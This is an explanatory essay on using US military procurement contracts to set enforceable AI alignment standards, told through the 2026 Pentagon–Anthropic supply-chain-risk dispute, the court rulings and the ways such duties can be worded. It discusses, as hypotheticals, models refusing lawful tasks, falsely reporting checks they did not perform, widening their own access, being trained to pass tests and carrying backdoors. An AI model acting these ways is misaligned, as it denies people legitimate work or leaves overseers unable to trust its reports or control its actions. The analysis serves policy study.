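# Using defense procurement to set enforceable alignment standards for AI

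## How militaries buy AI, and what an alignment requirement would be

Defense procurement is how a country buys goods and services for its armed forces. Since the mid-2020s those purchases have included general-purpose AI models, which write, analyze, plan and increasingly act inside other software. A few companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable models, and many smaller firms build products on them. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 one of its offices signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026).

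The US government already uses its contracts to make companies protect whistleblowers, report on the veterans they employ and secure their computer networks. In principle, it could also make them deliver models that behave as intended. Whether that would work depends on exactly what the government requires and whether the requirement applies to the company that trained the model.

### What the buyer would be asking for

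AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what the people responsible for it want. For a military buyer, it means more narrowly that a model does what its authorized users intend, within the law and any stated limits, without deceiving them or taking unauthorized actions. If a logistics officer asks for a new fuel delivery plan, for example, an aligned model uses the stocks in the database rather than invented ones, reports any file it failed to open, and leaves alone an ordering system that it can reach but isn't authorized to use. A model that plans badly because it cannot do the arithmetic is a poor product, but it is misaligned only if it does something like skip the arithmetic and report having done it. The officer may be unable to tell from a single bad plan which problem caused it, which is one reason alignment is harder to specify in a contract than,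 say, a missile's range.

Public argument about military AI tends to run together three different things that a contract can contain.

A *use restriction* limits what the customer may do. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a term under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The government makes this promise to the lab, and an intelligence analyst could break it even if the model works flawlessly.

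A *behavior duty* is a supplier's promise about how the model will behave. A contract for an AI agent that sorts drone footage might prohibit the agent from widening its own access permissions, redirecting a sensor without an operator's approval, or marking a file as reviewed without opening it. Evidence of a breach would come from the model's own record of actions.

A *process duty* concerns how the developer works. For instance, the lab would have to test each new version of a model for deception and unauthorized action before putting it on a classified network, and keep the results for Pentagon inspectors. A lab that skips the tests breaks this duty even if its model behaves well. Full compliance doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the model may still misbehave in a way the tests didn't cover.

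Behavior duties and process duties are both alignment requirements because both are meant to make a model act as intended. A use restriction is not an alignment requirement, and a supplier can want use restrictions while resisting behavior and process duties.

The confusion comes from refusals. A lab that objects to some use can prohibit it in the contract, but it can also train the model to refuse or run filters that block the request, so the customer experiences the lab's policy as model behavior. OpenAI has said that it relies on such technical controls, which it calls its safety stack. Tillipman asks what happens when the stack blocks something the contract allows, and the disclosed terms do not settle this. Requirements on model behavior can also remove limits the supplier chose. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause under which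 an AI system could not refuse a task because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon's any-lawful-use policy similarly lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's rules. A demand for an "aligned" model therefore has little content until somebody specifies whose intentions count and which limits apply.

### Three routes into the Pentagon

In a standard contract, a government contracting officer signs with a company under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, and the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to it. These rules supply most of the contract's text as numbered clauses, along with a procedure for disputes. If the company is the AI lab itself, the contract binds the party that trains the model.

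How much the officer can add depends on which part of the FAR governs the purchase. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* (2026), describe Part 12, the rules for commercial products and services, as the most common route for federal AI purchases. Part 12 stems from a 1994 statute and the idea that the government should shop as a business does. Agencies must research the market and, where a suitable commercial item exists, buy it on roughly the same terms as other customers. Goodwin and Salem conclude that Part 12 is a poor tool for compelling a supplier to disclose how it trained a model or to open its audit logs. They are writing about civilian agencies that use AI to draft regulations, but a defense official who wanted a lab's records of its deception tests would face the same problem.

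The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* limits which clauses contracting officers can put in commercial contracts. The order has applied since February 1, 2026, and replaces part of the FAR while the government rewrites the whole regulation. It prescribes about thirty clauses for commercial contracts, on subjects such as gratuities, hexavalent chromium, certain magnets and CMMC, the program for verifying suppliers' cybersecurity. None deals with how software behaves. Further clauses apply to special categories such as classified systems or working dogs. A contracting officer may use any other clause from the FAR or its defense supplement, the DFARS, only if the regulations require it or it fits customary commercial practice.

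The exception for customary practice deserves more attention than it gets. If labs routinely promised their banking and hospital customers something definite about model behavior, a contracting officer could ask for the same promise under the existing rule. Without that custom, someone would have to change the regulation before the officer could ask for it.

The other option is to negotiate tailored terms under FAR Part 15. Goodwin and Salem recommend this for consequential uses of AI and accept that it is slower. It is harder for the Pentagon to do this if it has already bought the item commercially. Under the same class deviation, an earlier commercial purchase counts as a finding that the item is commercial. To buy it any other way, the head of the contracting activity (a senior official above the contracting officer) must determine that the earlier treatment was wrong or no longer fits.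 Once a lab has sold its model to the Pentagon as an ordinary commercial service, the lighter terms are therefore the baseline for the next negotiation.

An **Other Transaction (OT) agreement** made under the Pentagon's OT authority is not subject to the FAR or the DFARS, according to a Federal Register notice. The Department of Defense (2024) describes OTs in its training slides as a way to attract small businesses and "nontraditional" contractors that might otherwise avoid defense work. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an OT. According to Tillipman, press coverage suggests that other recent deals with labs are also OTs, though OpenAI has not said which instrument it signed.

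In an OT, the government usually contracts directly with the lab, so the agreement can bind the developer, and no regulation stops an official from asking for an alignment requirement. An OT is probably the easiest place in the procurement system to write one, but also the easiest place to forget one, because it contains only the clauses the parties put in. Much therefore depends on whether the official negotiating the agreement knows what to ask for. Tillipman's commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes an acquisition workforce depleted by retirements, buyouts and layoffs, which is a bad sign for writing custom clauses on a subject this technical.

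After a prototype project under an OT, the Pentagon can award the same company a follow-on production deal if it awarded the prototype competitively and the company completed it successfully. The parties could, but don't have to, make passing behavior tests part of the definition of success. If they did, a lab whose model failed the tests would lose this easier path to the larger contract.

Current policy favors commercial purchases and OTs, the two routes least likely to include an alignment clause by default. The acquisition strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 emphasizes, among other things, a stronger preference for commercial products and the greatest possible use of OTs, according to *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

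Often the lab is a **subcontractor**, and its only agreement is with the prime contractor that holds the government contract and buys the model. The prime contractor may be an integrator, which builds the model into a larger military system, or a cloud provider, which sells access to the model along with computing. A contracting officer is not allowed to consent to a subcontract that would oblige the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor. A duty in the government's contract reaches the lab through *flow-down*, a requirement that the prime contractor put the same clause in its subcontracts.

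Officials mostly cannot use flow-down for commercial products. The Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026) reproduces the revised FAR text on subcontracting, which the Pentagon adopted through the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*. Under that text, officials must not require a contractor to apply any clause to its commercial suppliers outside a fixed list of twenty-one. The listed clauses cover matters such as human trafficking, paid sick leave, security exclusions and the use of US-flagged ships, but again none covers the behavior of AI. The rule also covers the contractor's own divisions, subsidiaries and affiliates, so it applies even when a technology group's government-sales arm signs the contract and the group's own AI lab supplies the model.

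The Pentagon places a matching limit on the contractor. Under the DFARS's *Subcontracts for Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023), a contractor may not put a DFARS clause into a commercial subcontract, at any tier, unless that clause provides for it. The Pentagon took more than five years to finish this rule, LexBlog notes, and it carries out an instruction from Congress in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. The purpose was to spare commercial firms defense paperwork, which is reasonable for makers of bolts and office software. Frontier models get the same treatment because companies sell them to the public too.

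An alignment requirement could still reach a lab working as a commercial subcontractor. The Pentagon could issue a DFARS clause whose text extends to commercial subcontracts, or the prime contractor could negotiate, in its own words, whatever promises it needs from the lab. In cost-reimbursement and some other contracts, the Pentagon requires the contractor's subcontracts to include any clauses needed to carry out the prime contract. But the contractor initially decides what is needed, and the lab can refuse.

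The lists are not final. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that the council in charge of the FAR has proposed to make the overhaul permanent, with changes that go well beyond the deviations. Anyone who wants an alignment clause to flow down to commercial suppliers can push for it during that rulemaking.

### One model, traced from lab to user

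In early 2026 the Pentagon had access to Claude both through Anthropic's own OT and through Palantir, a data-analytics company whose Maven Smart System brought Claude onto classified networks. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets there for the US campaign in Iran. This continued even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over use restrictions.

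Suppose the Pentagon had wanted to require the lab to test each new version of the model for unauthorized action and hand over the results before that version went live on a classified network. The default rules would treat this modest process duty as follows, though the private terms between Palantir and Anthropic could change the outcome.

If the testing requirement is in Anthropic's other transaction (OT) agreement, it applies only to what Anthropic delivers under that agreement. The copy of Claude in Maven, which is used to produce targets, is supplied under a different agreement. Unless the drafters also covered it, the Pentagon would have test results for the OT deployment but none for the copy in Maven.

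If the Pentagon instead puts the duty in its contract with Palantir, Palantir is bound by it. Palantir did not train the model and cannot do the lab's testing, so it needs a promise from Anthropic. Assuming that Claude counts as a commercial service, the contracting officer cannot order Palantir to pass the clause down, because the clause is not on the list. Palantir may ask for the promise anyway, and Anthropic may give it. If Anthropic refuses, Palantir has guaranteed something about a model whose development it cannot see. A careful contractor would try to strike the clause before signing, or charge for the risk. If a cloud provider sits between the two companies, the clause can be dropped at a second point, since the DFARS limit applies at every tier.

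Behavior duties face a different problem on this path, because the integrator also shapes how the system behaves. It connects the model to data feeds and tools, writes its standing instructions and sets its permissions. The targeting officer sees the behavior of the combined system. If that system marks a proposed target as cross-checked when no check took place, Anthropic can blame Palantir's instructions and Palantir can blame the model. The officer who relied on the mark has no agreement with either company.

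When a lab's model reaches the military through an integrator, the contracts in between can omit the lab's restrictions on the government as easily as the government's requirements for the lab. Tillipman points out that a developer's direct agreement with the Pentagon may not settle how the military uses the model in the field, because the integrator's commercial agreement may govern instead.

### The case for regulating through purchases

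The most obvious reason to use contracts, despite their many gaps, is that suppliers who want the revenue will accept the terms. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) puts federal contract awards at over $760 billion a year, of which $3.3 billion went to AI capabilities in 2022. *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) describes the Defense Department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer. However, the AI share was under half of one percent, and the figure predates the Pentagon's large agreements with frontier labs. It is better evidence of the government's leverage over defense contractors in general than over any one lab.

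A second attraction is that an agency can decide what to buy without waiting for Congress to pass a general law on AI. Rubenstein (2020), in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that nothing stopped contracting officials from judging bids partly on ethical grounds, although few did. Scoring bids is useful when a subcontractor supplies the model, because a prime contractor that offers a better-tested model gets a higher score without any requirement having to flow down to the subcontractor. The Department of War already requires officials to weigh supply chain risk in this way when they buy certain sensitive information technology. The weakness is that a score affects only who wins the award, and afterwards the supplier owes only what the contract requires.

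The claim that no new law is needed is also somewhat overstated. Successive administrations have issued memoranda on how agencies should buy AI, but Notice & Comment stresses that these bind only the agencies. Suppliers have no obligations under them until an agency turns them into contract terms, and then the limits on commercial buying apply again. An alignment duty that reliably reached labs through integrators would require at least a new regulation.

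Scholars have been most interested in the argument that procurement standards spill over into the wider industry. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, treat purchasing standards as "soft law". In their account, suppliers adapt to the standards, and the suppliers' example may then spread good practice through the industry. Schoemaker sees this in cybersecurity, where companies extended practices they had built for federal contracts to their commercial business, and the federal framework became a de facto standard worldwide. The parallel with AI seems to me only partly sound when applied to models rather than companies.

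A company tends to run one network for all its customers, so securing it for the Pentagon also protects the others. But a lab can train or configure a separate version of its model for the military, and good behavior in that version doesn't improve the public one. Requirements for how the lab works, such as keeping a permanent team that tests for deception, seem more likely to benefit the public version too.

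Some evidence suggests that Pentagon decisions affect the commercial market, though it comes from the exclusion of a company rather than from a standard. After the designation of Anthropic, a lawyer for the company told a court that at least 100 customers, from drug makers to financial firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, Axios reported. Anthropic was seeking relief from the court at the time, so it had an incentive to stress the damage.

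Another argument is that when buyers don't specify how an AI system should behave, its designers make policy choices for them. For example, designers of a system that flags vehicles in drone footage have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each missed target. Rubenstein writes that buying AI often amounts to buying policy choices from private companies. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) had already made this point at length, with evidence from civilian government. It cites a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and the details of its development. More recently, the Federation of American Scientists examined thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate,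 while 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Neither study covers defense, but both suggest that buyers rarely make these policy choices themselves unless they are required to.

Mulligan and Bamberger criticize a "procurement mindset" in which officials treat a system full of policy choices as ordinary equipment. Procurement law covers price, competition and fairness to bidders. It doesn't provide for public participation, and generally only a losing competitor can challenge an award. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make these policy choices through the open, reasoned procedures of administrative law. They do not conclude that governments should regulate through purchasing, though their title might suggest it. Tillipman extends their objection to the military, arguing that parties who negotiate terms in private can also amend them in private.

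She also points out that a contract binds only those who sign it, a limit that no drafting can remove. An alignment requirement in a Pentagon contract creates no duty for a lab that stays out of the defense market, or for a foreign developer whose model an adversary uses. It also gives a hospital running the same model no right to complain. If the military downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, there may be no supplier to make a promise. Rubenstein (2021), in *Acquiring Ethical AI*, accepts that procurement law cannot solve every problem of government by algorithm, but maintains that nobody will solve those problems without it.

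## What the Pentagon now asks of AI suppliers

A contract contains an alignment requirement only if someone in the government wants one. Since the start of 2026, the Pentagon has instead pressed AI suppliers to drop their own limits on what the military may do with their models. It pressed Anthropic so hard that the company sued in two courts. The rulings disagree, but the evidence behind them shows in unusual detail what a military buyer objects to in a model.

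### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI priorities in a six-page memorandum issued on January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). His only remark about alignment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, and he may have meant it more loosely than an AI researcher would. His position has some logic, since a military that adopts AI too slowly could lose to one that adopted it sooner. But he orders officials to measure deployment speed, usage and effects on missions, but not how often models deceive their users or exceed their authority. Without that information, it is hard to know whether moving faster is worth the risk.

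Hegseth's main demand is that suppliers let the department use their AI for any lawful purpose. He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explains that, in practice, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

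An any-lawful-use term covers the customer's conduct, so it is compatible with an alignment requirement. The Pentagon could reserve the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and, in the same contract, require the lab to deliver a model that doesn't falsify its own records.

Other parts of the strategy make that combination less likely. Hegseth wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The only other primary criterion is the objectivity of a model's answers, which does concern the model's behavior. A lab that took an extra month to test its military version for deception would risk missing the 30-day target, and nothing in the strategy would reward it for the tests.

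Hegseth also lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. On its face, that power covers any alignment requirement that exists only as Pentagon policy, and perhaps one in a regulation. Congress would have to write the requirement into law to ensure that the board couldn't waive it.

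### The dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public chronology of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed its direct agreement with the company.

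Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for defense work prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It allowed many others, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or see what military users typed, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce. The Pentagon insisted on a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

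Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them mostly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

That last worry is about misalignment in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could not promise that the model would behave as intended in these two settings, so it asked the customer not to use it there, much as a crane maker sets a maximum load. A supplier that can't accept a duty to make its model behave a certain way can restrict the model's use instead. A buyer interested in alignment could negotiate the terms of that restriction, for instance by agreeing with the supplier on a reliability test that would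 end it once a model passed.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said that he had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation would treat it as a danger.

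Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written its risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

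### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a risky technology supplier. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage information technology or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed one case there and another in California, both on March 9.

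In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She read the 2010 law as aimed by Congress at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Under that reading, a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly and stubbornly about contract terms.

Lin also found the Pentagon's technical case weak. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems. The model doesn't change by itself, and a new version goes into use only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

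That left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart, and Lin concluded that the government had lost trust because of what the company said in public. In his memorandum, Michael tied the rising risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin therefore found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic under the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, and that Hegseth had skipped legally required steps, including a reasoned look at less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

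Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked, and Lin did not rule that it had to keep Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. Nothing in her reasoning would stop the Pentagon from choosing a vendor on the basis of alignment.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on September 25, by two votes to one. In April, the same three judges had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

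In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk that the 2018 law covers. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract prohibited Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

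The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The 2018 law allows notice to come after the decision in urgent cases. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

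The courts described the underlying incidents quite differently. The best documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Lin wrote in the order that the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the incident involving the military operation, as Lin describes it, an Anthropic executive only raised a question with a software vendor. The company did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it.

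Lin's account of the facts seems stronger because so much of it went unrebutted. The majority didn't have to find that Anthropic was an adversary to reach its result, because the law it was applying covers "any person". It also left it largely to the Secretary to balance the risks from a new technology.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

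On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the law professor Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, when Congress's own statements suggest that it had other threats in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

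Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still counts against the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

### When a refusal is a safeguard and when it is a defect

Underneath the legal arguments is a practical disagreement about what it means when a model declines a task.

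For a developer, a refusal is often the only protection available at the moment of use. A lab selling to the public can't check who is typing or why. A question about how a pathogen spreads could come from an epidemiologist or from someone planning an attack. The lab may decide that it is better to turn away some epidemiologists than to help one attacker, and train the model to decline such questions.

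A public health agency that buys the same model sees a product that doesn't do its job. For a military, the consequences can be much worse. Suppose a planner asks a model at night to rank air-defense sites for a strike the next morning, and the model refuses because the request resembles something it was trained to reject. The planner can't tell whether the refusal came from the lab's policy, an overcautious filter or an error, or whether rephrasing the request would work. She has lost time and can no longer rely on the tool in her planning.

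The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic's AI might not work as the government wants, which doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas at the oral argument: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

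Michael gave a concrete version of the same worry in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, if the exception worked as Michael described, a commander would understandably find it unacceptable.

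The Pentagon can, however, test for refusals in advance. It already tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate the intended work, and it could reject a version that declines too many of them. These tests won't find every refusal, especially in an operation nobody foresaw, but they are a milder remedy than exclusion, and the Pentagon could apply them equally to every lab.

A buyer also shouldn't want a model that never refuses. An aligned agent refuses to widen its own access when an intruder in a logistics system tells it to, and it refuses to follow instructions hidden in a document it has to summarize. Any meaningful alignment requirement would oblige the model to refuse in such cases. So the Pentagon and the labs really disagree about who sets a model's limits, not whether it should have any.

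The D.C. Circuit's decision makes that question more pressing for suppliers. The majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had encoded for its own reasons as support for finding a supply chain risk. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, and a secretary unhappy with one of them could use the same reasoning to make a similar case. The Pentagon would find it much harder to object to refusals specified in its own contract. If the ruling stands, a careful lab therefore has a reason to want the expected limits in writing, which is probably the most useful thing the dispute has done for the idea of an alignment clause.

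Michael warned that a model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and the government's lawyers argued that a supplier could introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to detect. People who work on AI alignment take both concerns seriously. But the government admitted that they apply to every black-box model, and removing Anthropic does not address the risk from the others. If officials took this risk as seriously as they claimed in court, the natural response would be to require all their suppliers to provide evidence about how they train and test their models. The January strategy contains no such requirement.

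### OpenAI's terms, and who decides what is lawful

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal just as the break with Anthropic became public. The disclosed terms combine the government's promise about domestic surveillance with the company's technical controls. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his remark should carry somewhat less weight.

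Both companies' approaches have weaknesses. Anthropic had firm prohibitions on paper but no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI can enforce its limits if its controls run on the military's version, but its promise about surveillance depends on the word "intentionally". Controls that never block anything the Pentagon wants to do aren't much of a restraint, but if OpenAI's controls block a lawful task, the company will be in the position that got Anthropic into trouble, with restrictions inside the product that stop government users. The D.C. Circuit has now made that risk plainer.

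Other suppliers were available, as Hegseth had told Anthropic. The Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026. A lab that insists on a restriction can keep its own model from being used in a way it opposes, but it can't prevent that use when a rival will supply a comparable model.

Critics of the any-lawful-use approach also have a serious objection, which is that the government ends up interpreting the limits on itself. An engineer can't check whether a use is lawful the way they would check a setting, so somebody has to decide what the law permits. Under an any-lawful-use term, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first.

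An any-lawful-use term could permit mass surveillance. An agency may lawfully hold travel records, purchase histories and public social media posts on millions of people, more than any team of analysts could read. A model could combine them into a profile of each person. Every step might be legal under rules that Congress wrote when combining the records this way was impractical, but most people would still call the result mass surveillance. Amodei made essentially this point to the Pentagon.

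The Pentagon can fairly reply that elected officials, unlike Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, answer to voters. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it rather than leave the matter to a software company's terms of service. But this is an argument for legislation, and until Congress acts, the any-lawful-use term allows surveillance that current law fails to prohibit.

Tillipman's objection to settling military AI policy in private negotiations applies to both sides here, and the Anthropic case supports it. The company's two prohibitions governed the military's use of Claude for about two years, but they stopped mattering once the Pentagon decided to buy from someone else, which required no vote or public rule. An alignment requirement that existed only in a negotiated agreement would be just as easy to lose. The Pentagon could agree to drop it, and the supplier, relieved of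 a duty, would have no reason to sue.

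## How an alignment duty can be worded

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives labs a reason to want their models' limits in writing. A lab that wants this has to agree with the buyer on what kind of promise to make. The contract can require a result, a score, a way of working, a set of documents or a statement about known faults. A clause on political bias that is already in use contains some version of each. It comes from the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter that orders the department's contracting officers to include it in their AI contracts.

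### Five kinds of promise

An **outcome duty**, the simplest kind to write, forbids the model from doing a certain thing. The Department of Energy requires that a model's default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". For an AI agent, the duty might be never to delete a file without approval, so that even one unapproved deletion is a breach, however careful the lab was.

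The customer is best placed to see the deletion because it holds the logs. The lab often can't see it, just as Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed into Claude. The lab would be guaranteeing behavior it can't observe, from a product that may answer the same question differently each time. Many suppliers would refuse, charge for the risk, or insist on words like "reasonable efforts", which would make the duty about how hard the lab tried rather than what the model did. A supplier can also meet an outcome duty by making the product worse. For example, a model can avoid favoring a party by declining every political question. An agent can avoid deleting anything on its own by asking for approval at every step, but its user soon starts approving without reading.

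With a **measured threshold**, the parties agree how often the model may fail. The Department of Energy tells its officers to specify minimum accuracy but suggests no figure. If a contract allows one unauthorized action per thousand test tasks, a worse score is a breach, and whoever runs the test can see it. But an agent with exactly that failure rate, handling 10,000 tasks a day, would take about ten unauthorized actions daily without breaching the contract, even if one of them wiped a maintenance database. A drafter can set a stricter limit for the most damaging actions. It is harder to stop a supplier from training the model on tasks that resemble the test, which can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere.

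An alignment duty can be worded as a **process duty**. The Department of Energy, for example, wants "documented evaluations reasonably designed to detect" bias, so a contractor breaches the duty by running no evaluation, or one that no competent person would have designed that way. The lab's engineers would know about a breach, but the buyer sees only a report. A supplier could run an easy test, describe it at length and change nothing, and any later dispute would be about the word "reasonably". The drafter can reduce that problem by naming the test and the person who must stop a release if the model fails. However, a named test goes out of date, and the buyer may learn little about an agent from a test written for chatbots.

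Under a **disclosure duty**, the supplier must give the buyer information, such as a description of the model's limitations or advance notice of a change. A buyer will notice immediately if a document is missing, but may never learn that a paragraph was left out. The Department of Energy asks for the characteristics of a system's data only "where reasonably knowable", and for notice of changes to training sources only "to the extent known and disclosable". A reluctant lab could use those phrases to justify leaving out a good deal. It could also meet the duty by putting an alarming test result deep in a long appendix, and it would not have to fix the faults it disclosed.

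In a **warranty about known defects**, the supplier states that it knows of no case in which the model did a certain thing, apart from those on an attached list. The warranty is false if somebody at the lab knew of another case. This suits AI fairly well, because the lab only has to be honest about what it has seen. Proof would usually have to come from the lab's own messages and test records, so the buyer depends on an employee or a lawsuit to learn of a breach. A lab could also avoid the warranty by not looking for defects, so the contract needs a process duty as well. The Department of Energy asks for a warranty that is safer for the contractor, who states only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, so a false answer isn't a breach.

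### Truthful and neutral models

The Energy clause carries out an executive order on "woke AI" that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order allows agencies to buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it follows two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Under the same principle, developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

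The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing instructions, known as M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
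- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the kinds of output its filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. It can also ask about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Vought advises against demanding a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

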